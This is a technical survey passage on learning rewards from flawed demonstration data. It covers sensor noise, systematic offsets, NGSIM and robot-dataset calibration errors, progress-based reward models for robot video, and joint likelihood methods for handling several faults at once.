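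Random errors in position need correcting too, because they cancel in some features but not in others. Suppose the courier tries to follow a line along the pavement and strays from it with a standard deviation of 1 metre. GPS noise with a standard deviation of 4.07 metres, the figure from Newson and Krumm's test drive, leaves the average position unchanged but raises the average squared distance from the line from 1 to about 17.6 square metres. If the reward is −k·d², where d is the distance from the line, the Boltzmann model predicts an average squared distance of 1/(2k). The learner therefore infers k = 0.028 instead of 0.5 and greatly underestimates how much the courier cares about staying on the line.

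Subtracting the noise variance, 16.6, gives the right answer. An analyst who overestimates the noise's standard deviation as 4.2 metres would subtract more than the total variance and get a negative variance, which is as impossible as a pavement share above 100%.

*Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026) uses a more general correction of this type. Inverse optimal control is the branch of control theory that infers a cost function from behaviour. The method combines the observation model with the system's known dynamics to estimate the moments of the true trajectory (averages of its powers and products) from the noisy observations. It then fits the cost to the estimated moments.

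### Reconstructing a trajectory from noisy readings

For a longer trajectory, the learner can consider every true trajectory τ that might lie behind the record y:

P(τ | y, w) ∝ P(y | τ) · P(τ | w)

The first factor is the observation model, and the second is the probability of the trajectory under the current reward weights. EM then works as it does for missing stretches, except that the expectation step covers whole trajectories. On the misread file, the gap starts at 0, rises to 1.07, 1.53 and 1.75 over the first three rounds, and approaches 2.

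At a gap of 2, a walk recorded on the lawn has a 45% chance of having been on the pavement. Assigning each walk to its more likely route gives a wrong estimate of the gap. While the estimated gap is below 2.2, a walk recorded on the lawn is more likely to have been there, so the learner reproduces the misread file and its gap of 1.42. Above 2.2, the pavement is more likely whatever the camera recorded, so the learner assigns every walk to the pavement and the estimated gap grows without limit.

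Kitani and colleagues' *Activity Forecasting* (2012), an early attempt at IRL from noisy observations, predicts where people in video footage will walk. Its learner treats the real path as hidden and learns how much weight to give the tracking software's output, so that unreliable observations count for less. In the courier's case, a reading from a camera with a 10% error rate multiplies the odds of a route by 9. A weight of 0.63 would reduce this to 9^0.63 ≈ 4, the right factor for a 20% error rate. Learning the weight is therefore similar to learning the error rate, and it takes more than one reading per walk.

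In Kitani and colleagues' model, observations depend only on where the person is. Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, needed observations that also depend on the action. They returned to the problem of a robot that must slip past a patroller, but let the robot listen when it could not see the patroller. One loudness measurement indicates the patroller's distance, but it takes at least two to tell whether the patroller is approaching or leaving.

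They therefore treat the sound over a whole time step as one observation. Loudness falls with the square of distance, so a robot moving in a straight line at constant speed produces the curve

f(t) = k / (at² + bt + c)

The learner fits this curve to the sound samples from each time step and uses the fitted constants as the observation. The curve also covers moments without a sample. (Their proof measures distance from the robot's starting point instead of from the microphone, but the curve has the same form either way.)

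Shahryari and Doshi compared EM with a simpler method that picks the state and action that best explain the observation at each time step, ignoring whether the patroller could have moved between the chosen states. In simulations, EM had the lower inverse learning error as the noise increased. In tests with real robots, the learner had 30 minutes to listen, learn and reach the goal unseen. EM succeeded in seven runs out of ten, the simpler method in four, and attacking at a random time in one. Ten runs are too few to establish that EM beats the simpler method, although its advantage over random attacks is unlikely to be due to chance. In every run, the learner already had an observation model for the sound.

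### Readings caused by other objects

A sensor can also work correctly but detect something other than the demonstrator. For example, a camera that looks for the courier's blue jacket may find someone else's blue shirt. Bogert and Doshi (2021), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments*, give every reading a hidden label that identifies its source as either the demonstrator or one of a known list of other objects. This resembles sorting mixed demonstrations by task, except that the learner sorts individual readings rather than whole demonstrations.

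The recognition software supplies an initial probability η for each source. The learner combines it with how likely each source is to produce the reading ω:

P(source | ω) ∝ η(source) · P(ω | source)

For the demonstrator, the last factor depends on the state and action at that moment, which the learner infers partly from the current reward. Suppose the software gives a blue patch on the lawn a 60% chance of being the courier and 40% of being a visitor. The rest of the track puts the courier on the pavement, where the courier would cause this reading 5% of the time. The visitor would cause it 50% of the time. The probability that the patch is the courier then falls to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.20) = 13%.

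Bogert and Doshi tested the method in a five-by-five grid with 40 readings per time step, split evenly on average between the demonstrator and the other objects. With 13 other objects, about three of the 40 readings came from the demonstrator. The method still did almost as well as a learner that received the true trajectories, provided the initial source probabilities were informative. In this test, the correct source got a probability of 60% in four cases out of five. A learner that attributed every reading to the demonstrator made no error without other objects, but its error rose quickly as objects were added.

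The model can also use indirect readings. In a larger simulated task, a mirror behind a robot let the learner see what the robot was doing when the direct view was blocked. Bogert and Doshi mention temporary sensor failures as another reason for the model but do not test them separately. During a failure, the learner would have to rely on neighbouring time steps, the current reward and any indirect readings. The method also needs a complete list of the other objects, which is realistic in a workshop but less so on a public path.

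### Learning an unknown observation model

If the error rate is unknown, repeated readings of the same event can help to estimate it. If two equally accurate cameras record the same walks and make independent errors at a rate ε, they disagree on 2ε(1 − ε) of the walks, so disagreement on 18% of walks implies an error rate of 10%. (A rate of 90% would also fit, but that is easy to rule out.) The estimate is too low if the same shadow causes errors in both cameras, because they then agree on the wrong reading.

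Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2023), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model*, learn the error rates from a single stream of video. Their method, RIMEO, describes each state and action by yes-or-no features, such as whether an onion is blemished. It assigns each feature j a probability Pⱼ that the sensor reads it correctly. The probability of recording o when the truth is g is then approximately

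P(o | g) ≈ ∏ⱼ (Pⱼ if feature j is the same in o and g, otherwise 1 − Pⱼ)

Many states share the same features, so the learner can estimate error rates even for states that never appear in the recordings.

There is no record of which readings were right, so RIMEO uses the confidence scores from image-recognition software. It averages the scores for each recorded state and action and searches for feature probabilities that reproduce the averages. If several sets do, it uses the one with the highest entropy. It then applies Shahryari and Doshi's EM method with the learned observation model, and updates the model and the reward as new recordings arrive.

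Confidence scores are useful here only if they match accuracy. If the courier's camera software reports 99% confidence in every reading but misreads 10% of them, a learner that relies on the scores will correct for only a 1% error rate. The corrected gap is then 1.46, hardly better than the 1.42 without correction.

Arora and colleagues tested RIMEO on video of a person removing blemished onions from a table. The learned policy chose the same action as the person in 96% of states. A similar method that estimated the error rates by treating the readings as correct reached about 70%. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which learns the reward with neural networks, reached at most 48%. A simulated robot then used each policy to sort 24 onions, half of them blemished.

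| Sorter | Blemished onions removed | Good onions removed by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrator | 7 | 0 |
| RIMEO | 8 | 1 |
| Readings treated as correct | 8 | 3 |
| AIRL | 5 | 4 |

The sorting results agree with the policy comparison, but the two methods that learned error rates differ by only two onions. In a separate test with artificial noise, RIMEO estimated the true error probabilities more accurately than the simpler method. But that noise flipped a few features independently, as RIMEO assumes, while poor light in a real recording could affect several features at once. Arora and colleagues list the independence assumption as a limitation and suggest that it may explain some of the remaining error.

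In *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Noisy Observations*, Shrestha (2025) found that noise in demonstrations harms AIRL and extended it with two techniques for estimating hidden information. In four simulated environments, the techniques were effective for learning the reward but less so for reproducing the expert's behaviour. Suresh and Doshi's (2022) marginal MAP method handles noise and gaps in demonstrations together, but it needs a known observation model.

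### Rewards that depend on a sequence of events

Some rewards depend on the order of events instead of the current state. A *reward machine* represents such a reward as a diagram of stages, such as fetching coffee and then taking it to an office. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) learn these diagrams from traces in which sensors sometimes miss events or report false ones.

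Even an accurate sensor can often be wrong when it reports a rare event. In one example, a grid has 108 squares, two of which contain coffee, and a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time. When the sensor detects coffee, the chance that coffee is there is only 65%, because any of the 106 empty squares can cause a false alarm. The method, Prob-IRM, calculates such probabilities with Bayes' rule and draws ten possible versions of each trace. It gives more weight to versions that come up often, then searches for a simple reward machine that fits versions with most of the total weight.

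This is not IRL, because the traces come from the learning agent's own attempts at the task rather than from a demonstrator. The agent also has error-free information about whether each attempt succeeded, failed or remained unfinished, which demonstration data may lack. The method's handling of noisy events could still be useful for demonstrations, especially if someone has marked which ones completed the task.

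Parac and colleagues tested 90% and 80% sensor confidence, adding noise only to the detection of the first event or events a task required. Prob-IRM solved nearly all the tasks, with some failures on the hardest grid task at 80%. A method that assumed the sensor output was correct did much worse under noise. At 80% confidence, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but performance began to fall at four and dropped drastically at five, because error-free traces of a success become exponentially rarer as the sequence gets longer.

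When all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine outperformed a correct handcrafted one. The handcrafted machine accumulated false evidence that the task was complete and ended some attempts too early, whereas the learned one did so more slowly. Good performance with noisy sensors therefore does not prove that a learned reward describes the task correctly.

### Errors that do not average out

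A *systematic* error pushes readings in the same direction whenever the same conditions occur. Suppose the middle of the pavement is 2 metres from the grass. With random GPS noise of 4.07 metres, a single reading of a pavement walk falls on the grass 31% of the time, but the average of 50 independent readings falls there less than 0.1% of the time. If the readings also have a constant offset of 5 metres towards the grass, a single reading falls on the grass 77% of the time and the average of 50 almost always does, so averaging makes the learner more certain of the wrong route.

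A timing error can reverse the preference inferred from a demonstration. Suppose a courier waits three seconds for each car to pass and then crosses the road. If the car sensor's time stamps are three seconds late, the courier appears in the data to wait at an empty road and then step out in front of a car. Comparing journeys in opposite directions can help separate clock errors from map errors. Late time stamps on position data place a traveller behind their true position, so the shift reverses direction on the return journey, while a map offset shifts positions the same way on both journeys.

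Some loggers repeat the last position when they lose the signal. If this happens for 20 seconds under the trees on every walk, the data show the courier standing still and then jumping 28 metres, which makes standing there look rewarding. If those 20 seconds are marked as missing, the learner can treat them as an ordinary gap and sum over the possible movements.

If a sensor's error rate depends on the light, the observation model has to include the light, or the inferred preference can vary with the time of day when the true preference doesn't. Suppose the courier's gap is 2 at all hours and half the walks take place after dark. The camera makes no mistakes in daylight but misreads 20% of walks in the dark. The inferred gaps are 2.00 by day and 0.99 by night, so the courier appears to care less about the grass at night. Correcting the pooled data with the average error rate of 10% gives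 the right overall gap of 2. But applying that rate to day and night separately gives gaps of 3.71 and 1.30, which makes the false difference more than twice as large.

A learner can also estimate an unknown offset, but behaviour alone may not determine it. A track five metres north of the pavement fits both a faulty GPS and a courier who likes walking there. The learner needs a fact that doesn't depend on the courier's preferences, for example that people cannot walk through walls. If the recorded tracks run through a building, and shifting them all five metres south moves them outside it, the offset is the better explanation.

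### The NGSIM motorway recordings

The US Department of Transportation's Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) program filmed traffic in 2005 and 2006 and converted the video into vehicle trajectories, which researchers have widely used to model how people drive. *The highD Dataset* (2018) describes false collisions and physically illogical speeds and accelerations in the raw trajectories, although the official catalogue page, *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Vehicle Trajectories and Supporting Data*, says the data give each vehicle's "precise location" every tenth of a second.

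Some sensor errors are random noise that grows when an analyst calculates speed from position, as *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) explains. In the sharper camera views, one pixel covers about 15 centimetres of road. Independent position errors of that size, in measurements a tenth of a second apart, produce errors of about 2 metres per second in speed and 37 metres per second squared in acceleration, which is far more acceleration than a car can achieve. Smoothing reduces these errors but can also blur the moment when a driver starts or stops.

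*Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras* (Coifman and Li, 2024) reports systematic errors in the recordings of Interstate 80 in California, which smoothing cannot remove. Seven cameras on a 30-storey building each filmed a different stretch of the road. The people who prepared the data assumed that each camera's view began exactly where the previous one ended, but the views overlapped by about 1 to 3.7 metres. The trajectories include that distance twice, so vehicles appear to speed up at each of the six boundaries. If smoothing spreads an overlap of 1.5 metres over one second, a car travelling at 10 metres per second appears to reach 11.5 metres per second.

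A learner whose reward depends on location could conclude that drivers prefer to go faster at six particular points on the road. Data from more vehicles would make the pattern clearer, since nearly all of them appear to speed up there. Coifman and Li found that a plot of median speed against position is enough to reveal the fault, because most lanes have peaks near the camera boundaries.

To measure the overlaps, they join the end of each vehicle's track in one camera to the start of a track in the next, try different distances between the cameras, and keep the distance that makes the combined tracks smoothest. This method relies on the fact that vehicles cannot jump from one position to another, and needs no assumption about where drivers prefer to accelerate. If the best distance changes as they move the two track sections further apart, the cameras also have different scales. The correction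 factors for scale ranged from 0.97 to 1.05, so uncorrected speeds in neighbouring views could differ by several per cent even when a vehicle's actual speed stayed the same.

Other errors depend on the vehicle. The conversion from video to road positions assumes that everything the camera sees is at ground level. According to *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022), the NGSIM software often tracked parts of lorries and buses that were above the ground. This places the vehicle too far from the camera, and the error grows with the height of the part. A learner could mistake the resulting error in spacing for a preference about how closely to follow lorries. The same paper shows a vehicle that received another vehicle's identity after changing lanes, which combined two drivers' behaviour in one trajectory.

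Coifman and Li (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, had already concluded that cleaning or interpolating the published trajectories could not correct the errors. For the 2024 study, they tracked the vehicles again by hand from the video. The new data follow vehicles 14% further, include 23% more of them and no longer have the speed peaks. But for vehicles already in the original dataset, the new version keeps the old sideways positions and lane-change times. It is therefore better for learning how drivers choose their speed than for learning when they change lanes.

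### Camera positions in robot datasets

To match a robot's movements to a camera's images, a learner needs the camera's position and angle relative to the robot. A three-degree error in the angle shifts the estimated position of a cup one metre away by about 5 centimetres. The gripper then seems to close beside the cup instead of around it, and a reward based on the distance between gripper and cup peaks in the wrong place.

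DROID, a collection of 76,000 robot demonstrations from 564 scenes, includes a measured camera position for each scene. *cVLA* (2025) calls the calibration quality inconsistent and describes filtering the data by hand, and *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame* (2025) finds that the recorded positions are sometimes wrong, so the calibration is worth checking before use. Re-estimating a camera's position is difficult when the camera sees only part of the robot, as often happens in DROID. *CtRNet-X* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) detects which parts are visible and combines reliable points on them from many frames of an episode. Combining frames works only if the camera and the robot's base stay still throughout the episode.

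The effect of sensor errors on a learned reward depends on how the errors are distributed across scenes. A hundred more demonstrations from one badly calibrated scene would leave its 5-centimetre offset unchanged. If the offsets point in unrelated directions in different scenes, fitting one reward to all 564 scenes would average most of them out and place the reward's peak about 2 millimetres from the cup. The preference for being close to the cup would still look weaker than it is, because squared distances are never negative and so cannot cancel.

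*Towards Spatial Trace with Reasoning in Vision-Language Models for Robotics* (2025) describes a different cause in AgiBot World, a dataset of two-armed robots. Some robots moved during a demonstration while the recorded camera position stayed the same, so the calibration could be correct at the start and wrong later. The researchers removed these sequences by hand and looked for other errors by comparing the robot's calculated distance from the camera with the measured depth. On DROID, a similar check also removed some frames in which an object blocked the view. If views are blocked more often when a robot reaches behind things, a filter for sensor errors will selectively remove frames of that behavior.

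*CogACT2* (2026) repairs the calibration instead of discarding data. It finds the camera position that best fits the arm's known positions in space and its location in the image, then refines this estimate by comparing a computer-generated outline of the robot with the real one. Because the video and the robot's position log can be out of sync, the refinement adjusts for timing as well as camera position. Otherwise, a delay in the video could be mistaken for a displaced camera, and the correction would be wrong whenever the arm moved at a different speed or in a different direction.

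## Reward models trained on robot video

Robot datasets such as DROID also provide training data for a newer kind of reward function. A neural network takes video of a robot and a written instruction, such as "fold the towel", and predicts how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. A robot practising the task can use the prediction as its reward. According to *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the most common automatic labels are based on time. Frame t of a successful recording with T frames gets the label t/T, so the last frame always counts as complete.

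This approach assumes that the demonstrator makes steady progress and that each recording covers exactly one complete task. These assumptions replace an explicit model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. If training minimises squared error, the network's best prediction for a given video and instruction is the average of the labels that pair has in the training data. Faults in the recorded data therefore affect the reward through the labels or through the video itself.

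### Recordings that end too early or too late

Suppose that 20% of recordings stop when the task is only 60% complete, but their last frames still count as complete. At the 60% point, the average target is

0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.68

The reward left for finishing the task falls from 0.40 to 0.32. If training draws the same number of frames from every recording, the short recordings get more weight at this point, and the target rises to 0.72.

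The early endings also create a false peak. Up to the 60% point, the average target is about 1.13 times the true progress. After that point, only complete recordings remain, so the target equals the true progress. The target therefore falls from 0.68 to 0.65 as a robot advances from 60% to 65%. A network would probably smooth out this drop, but the reward could still discourage the robot from continuing.

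Recordings can also end too late. If the camera runs for 25% longer than the task takes, the frame in which the robot finishes gets a label of 0.80, and the label rises to 1.00 while the robot stands still. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) found that operators in some datasets stopped recording several frames late, and estimated where the task really ended by checking ten recordings from each data source. This corrects for a typical delay, but not for differences between recordings from the same source.

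A gap in the middle distorts the labels too. If frames 41 to 60 of a 100-frame video are missing, frame 40 gets a label of 0.50 and frame 61 gets 0.51, so the missing fifth of the task seems to contribute almost nothing. Labelling frames by their original time stamps avoids this without filling the gap, provided the clock is accurate.

### Accidental and deliberate mismatches

Suppose a dataset has 100 videos of a robot opening a drawer, but ten of them have the instruction "close the drawer". A few of the gardener's walks had little effect on the pooled count in the courier's file, but these ten videos can do much more damage, because genuine videos of closing look different and don't offset them. If no other examples pair an opening drawer with "close the drawer", the network learns to predict full progress for opening the drawer when the instruction is to close it.

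Deliberate mismatches can counteract this. If the training data also include 40 correctly labelled videos of opening, paired with "close the drawer" and a target of 0, the average target at the end falls from 1 to 10/50 = 0.20. The difference between a helpful mismatch and a harmful one is whether the label takes the mismatch into account:

| Training example | Final label if the mismatch is known | Final label if it is not |
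|---|---|---|
| The video stops at 60% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| The instruction describes an unrelated task | 0 | 1.00 |

Deliberately mismatching videos and instructions still relies on the original instructions being correct. If the ten misfiled videos are used as mismatches for "open the drawer", correct behaviour gets a target of 0, and the average target for a fully opened drawer across all 100 videos falls to 0.90. Finding and removing the misfiled videos first, as with demonstrations of other tasks, would prevent this.

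Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, deliberately pair videos with unrelated instructions and label these pairs 0. They also play part of a successful video forwards and then backwards. For example, a 100-frame video of a robot lifting a cup might run to frame 60 and then back to frame 40. It looks as if the robot reached for the cup and lost it, and the labels rise to 0.60 and fall to 0.40. Because the labels are still fractions of the original length, the network also learns what an unfinished task looks like.

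ReWiND would still be vulnerable to recordings that end early by accident. When it pre-trains a policy, it adds a success bonus to the last frame of each demonstration. A recording that stopped 60% of the way through would therefore get the bonus for an unfinished task. A person confirms success during the robot's later practice, but not during pre-training.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) cut successful videos short and use a language model to write instructions that the robot followed only partly or not at all. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" might earn partial credit and "clean the pot on the stove" no credit. A vision-language model then checks each example's score, from 1 to 5, against the video and rejects examples whose scores do not fit.

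Lee and colleagues measured the effect of these examples. A model trained without either type had an average error of 1.45 on the five-point scale, worse than its 1.03 before any reward training. Correct labels on successful demonstrations were therefore not enough, even with another dataset that included natural failures. Adding the altered instructions reduced the error to 1.08, and adding the shortened videos as well reduced it to 0.85.

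Part of this improvement probably comes from the test itself, which includes artificial examples of the same types. The error stayed at about 0.80 on natural robot attempts from RoboArena, which all three versions had in their training data. The experiment shows that correctly labelled mismatches help, but it does not measure the harm from accidental ones.

### Labels for tasks of uneven length

Time is a poor measure of progress when the same step takes much longer in some demonstrations than in others. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that in T-shirt folding, time-based labels for a fully flattened shirt could range from 0.2 to 0.8. For example, if one person flattens a shirt in 15 seconds and another takes 240, and both then fold it in 60, the flattened shirt is labeled 0.20 in the first demonstration and 0.80 in the second. This difference arises even with no camera errors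 or mistakes by the demonstrators.

Chen and colleagues instead ask annotators to mark where each stage begins and ends. They calculate the average share of time ᾱₖ that each stage k takes and label a frame as

y = P₍ₖ₋₁₎ + ᾱₖ · τ

P₍ₖ₋₁₎ is the total share of the earlier stages, and τ goes from 0 to 1 within the current stage. With only the two demonstrations above, flattening has an average share of 0.50, so both flattened shirts get a label of 0.50.

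Stage labels also help identify many recordings that end early, because a recording that stops at 60% usually lacks a stage. Chen and colleagues discard these recordings, along with those that contain serious mistakes. If mistakes are more common with badly crumpled shirts, this removes a disproportionate share of the difficult cases. One could instead keep the completed stages of a shortened recording and label them with the average shares from complete recordings.

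*Grana* (2026) uses more detailed annotations, which mark when a robot loses progress and whether each stage succeeds. If a robot drops a screw after completing six of nine stages, it still gets credit for those six. Both methods take a lot of annotation. *SARM2* (2026) avoids annotating stages for every new task by recognising 22 general classes of action.

### Moved and obstructed cameras

A camera fault changes the video but not the label. Suppose a robot arm blocks the camera's view of a cube as the cube reaches the top of a stack. From this angle, a cube on the stack looks the same as one that has fallen behind it. If 90% of the training videos with this view are successes labelled 1.00 and the rest are misses labelled 0.60, the best prediction is 0.96 for both, so the network gives nearly full reward for a failure.

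*AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured how camera viewpoint affects progress predictions on four simulated tasks. On the cube-pushing task, a version of Robometer adapted to the task had an average progress error of 0.07 from familiar directions and 0.16 from directions far outside them. Averaging its predictions with those from a second, fixed camera reduced the larger error to 0.11. Processing both videos together instead, with information about the cameras' positions, reduced it to 0.04.

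Averaging is less effective because a prediction from a camera with a blocked view still counts for half. On a stacking task, averaging did not reduce the error from familiar directions. Joint processing can use whichever camera captured the relevant evidence, but AnyviewMeter also needs accurate camera calibration, which some robot datasets lack.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, instead try to remove irrelevant visual changes. Their first network receives the instruction and learns the other information needed to reconstruct the video, such as lighting. A second network then must recover from the video the information that the instruction supplied, and the reward uses only that information. A wrong instruction could therefore interfere with separating the two kinds of information.

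Some robustness tests are too limited to show whether a camera fault matters. *RARM* (2026) added glare, a colour tint, a black box and a change of perspective to one successful attempt, and the predicted progress remained close to a straight line. A model that only tracked elapsed time would pass this test. *MARVL* (2026) switched cameras every five steps during a correct attempt, and the reward from an unmodified vision-language model fluctuated drastically. Both tests altered only the video being scored, so they do not measure the effect of camera faults in the training data.

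Moving the camera between training recordings is most harmful when its position correlates with the outcome. If a laboratory films successes from the left and failures from the right, the network can learn to recognise the camera angle instead of the result.

### Tests on failed and partial attempts

Liang and colleagues train Robometer on over a million recordings, including failures with no progress labels. The network learns to predict progress in successful recordings and to choose the better of two videos. These comparisons make a failed attempt useful even if nobody knows how far it got, because a success should rank above it. But if a recording that ends early is counted as a success, it would also rank above a failed attempt that got further.

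The table shows how design changes affect scores on successful demonstrations and on attempts of mixed quality. For ReWiND and Robometer, the score on demonstrations is the correlation with elapsed time, and the score on mixed attempts is the correlation with their correct ranking. For SARM, the two scores are the average squared error and the number of robot attempts correctly sorted into successes, partial successes and failures.

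| Change | Successful demonstrations | Attempts of mixed quality |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND without rewound video | 0.79 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.56 |
| ReWiND with the position of every frame | 0.79 → 0.85 | 0.82 → 0.71 |
| SARM without rewound video | 0.009 → 0.008 | 35 → 30 of 36 |
| Robometer without comparisons or failed attempts | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.64 → 0.31 |

The first column shows little of the damage in most cases, and in two it shows a slight improvement. Giving ReWiND the position of every frame makes it easier to predict progress by counting frames, which works on successful demonstrations but not on failures. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so it cannot detect the inflation caused by early endings. Predictions that rise steadily to 0.60 and to 0.68 both correlate perfectly with time.

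Lighting had a smaller effect in Chen and colleagues' test. When they varied the brightness of the video, SARM sorted 32 of the 36 attempts correctly instead of 35.

None of these studies isolates the effect of accidental early endings, wrong instructions or camera faults in the training data. A study could do this by adding one fault to clean recordings, leaving the labels uncorrected and comparing the resulting rewards. ReWiND's experiments do not remove its deliberately mismatched instructions, so they do not show how much those instructions contribute. One of ReWiND's failures was on a task where a robot passes a sponge between its arms and scrubs a plate. The sponge was partly hidden, but the camera angle was also poor and the training data included no two-armed robots.

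### How well the trained robots perform

A policy's success depends on the reward model, the robot's initial ability, how it explores and whether it receives other feedback. Zhang, Wu and colleagues therefore warn that a better policy does not prove that the reward measures progress accurately.

Several studies nevertheless report large improvements. An hour of practice with ReWiND raised a two-armed robot's average success rate from 12% to 68% on five tasks. Robometer raised another robot's success rate on a single-stage task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. In Lee and colleagues' own tests, RoboReward raised success from 5% to 50% on moving a toy and from 10% to 80% on opening a drawer. With rewards from a person, the same robot reached 75% and 90%.

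Chen and colleagues use SARM to weight 200 hours of demonstrations. Steps that increase predicted progress get more weight, and steps that reduce it get none. The resulting policy folded a flattened shirt in 10 of 12 trials and a crumpled one in 8 of 12. A policy trained without weighting folded the flattened shirt once and the crumpled one never, while one trained with weights from ReWiND's predictions succeeded six and three times, respectively. Recordings that end early could be especially harmful in this method because, with time-based labels, the false drop in predicted progress after the 60% point could remove the steps that the robot needs to continue.

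*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) shows that practising with a wrong reward can make a robot worse at a task. The robot stacked cups in 45% of trials before practice, but in 5% after practising with the original Robometer reward. Robometer had predicted about 50% progress before any cup moved, apparently because some cups were already stacked. The success rate fell even though the robot also received a human success label in every attempt.

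They then adapted Robometer with failures from one of four sources: a person guiding the robot's arm, the robot's own attempts, videos of human hands, or simulation. Average success on three tasks rose from 40% with the original reward to between 60% and 73%. Ten of the robot's own attempts per task improved the reward's accuracy, but 20 made it less accurate than the original. Training also lasted longer with more data, so either the extra attempts or the longer training could have caused the drop.

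Studies differ on how well a reward's accuracy predicts the success of a policy trained on it. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 in simulation. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues tested 15 combinations of reward and task on a real robot, and found that policy success had a correlation of only 0.40 with accuracy at ranking attempts and 0.24 with accuracy at detecting success. With so few combinations, the 0.40 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.76.

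The choice of models may also explain the difference. Lee and colleagues compared models at different stages of training, including one with no reward training, so the models' accuracy probably varied widely. Most of Thiruvenkadam and colleagues' models were adapted from Robometer and had more similar scores. Their accuracy test identified the faulty cup-stacking reward but could not reliably show which of the better rewards would produce the best policy.

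## Several faults at once, and testing the learned reward

Each correction described so far deals with one fault and assumes that the rest of the record is accurate. A real record can have several faults at once, and applying two valid corrections in the wrong order can do more harm than leaving the record alone.

Suppose trees hide half of the courier's lawn walks, and the camera assigns 10% of the remaining walks to the wrong route. With a true gap of 2, 1,000 walks leave about 799 pavement records and 142 lawn records, which gives a gap of 1.73. Reversing the misreading and then doubling the lawn walks restores the gap of 2. Doubling the lawn records first and then reversing the misreading gives 1.37, because 62% of those records are of pavement walks, none of which were hidden.

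When the file also mixes tasks, no order of correcting the faults is safe. Suppose the courier makes 80% of the rounds past ten lawns, the gardener makes the other 20%, and the camera misreads 20% of choices. A choice recorded on the lawn was really on the pavement 65% of the time if the courier made it, but only 3% of the time if the gardener did. Correcting a reading therefore requires identifying the task, but identifying the task requires an estimate of how reliable the readings are. If four of a round's ten readings are pavement, the probability that the courier made it is 7% with a perfect camera and 36% with this one.

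Filling in missing choices raises the same problem. Suppose 40% of choices are missing at random, and the analyst fills in each one using the overall pavement share of 72.8%. Even if someone then sorts every round correctly by person, the inferred reward differences are 1.52 and −0.56 instead of 2 and −2.

Bogert and Doshi (2022), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Process for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments*, compared step-by-step repair with joint inference in simulation. The learner watched a robot arm sort onions while a worker sometimes blocked the view, a passer-by wore a shirt the same blue as the gripper, and other onions lay nearby. One approach, which they describe as close to common practice, picked the most likely state and action at each time step and then ran IRL. Another picked the most likely source of each reading and kept only the readings attributed to the robot.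 Neither improved reliably as the number of demonstrations rose to ten.

Inferring the sources, the trajectory and the reward together brought the error close to zero with four or more demonstrations. But this method also needed informative starting probabilities for the source of each reading. When every source started out equally likely, more demonstrations did not reduce its error either.

### One likelihood for all the faults

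The alternative to repairing faults in sequence is to write down the probability of the file as it stands, including everything that could have happened to it. For one demonstration with readings y, this is

P(y | w, ρ) = Σₖ ρₖ · Σ_τ P(τ | wₖ) · ∏ₜ O(yₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

The outer sum covers the possible tasks, each with a share ρₖ and reward weights wₖ. The inner sum covers every true trajectory τ, and O is the observation model. Gaps need no separate treatment if "nothing seen" is included as a reading, because O then includes the probability that the sensor records nothing in each state.

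If the sensor is equally likely to fail everywhere, the probability of a gap is the same for every trajectory and doesn't affect the inference. Otherwise, a gap is evidence of where the demonstrator was. Suppose the camera misses 50% of lawn walks and 2% of pavement walks, and a delivery log lists a visit for which the camera recorded nothing. The probability that the courier crossed the lawn on that visit is 77%, compared with 12% for an average visit. A gap can also help identify the demonstrator. This camera misses 44% of the gardener's choices but only 8% of the courier's, so a gap is almost six times as likely if the demonstrator is the gardener.

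The inner sum looks impossible to compute. On a grid with 16 squares and four actions, there are about 10²⁷ sequences of 15 states and actions. However, what happens next depends only on the current state, so the learner can merge all the trajectories that reach the same state at the same time. Let αₜ(s) be the probability of the readings before time t together with being in state s at time t. Then

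αₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ_s Σ_a αₜ(s) · πₖ(a | s) · O(yₜ | s, a) · P(s′ | s, a)

The recursion starts from the probability of each starting state. Adding up α over all states after the last reading gives the probability of the whole record under task k. The grid example takes about 15,000 terms per task.

A joint likelihood keeps the corrections consistent with each other, but it adds no information. A camera set up back to front on 20% of rounds still explains the recorded data as well as the gardener's own behavior does. The rates in O have to come from test readings, a second sensor or repeated measurements. If one of them is wrong, the inferred tasks and rewards can be wrong too.

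### Marginal MAP estimation

Suresh and Doshi (2022), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, apply this approach to a single task with gaps and misreadings. Marginal MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimation picks the most probable reward after summing over everything hidden, so it maximises

ln P(w) + Σ_y ln P(y | w)

P(w) is a bell-curve prior on each weight, and the second sum covers the recorded demonstrations. The method starts with weights drawn from the prior, computes the demonstrator's Boltzmann policy, and adjusts the weights in the direction that increases this total. Recomputing the direction is slow, so the method reuses an earlier one as long as the same policy remains optimal under the new weights.

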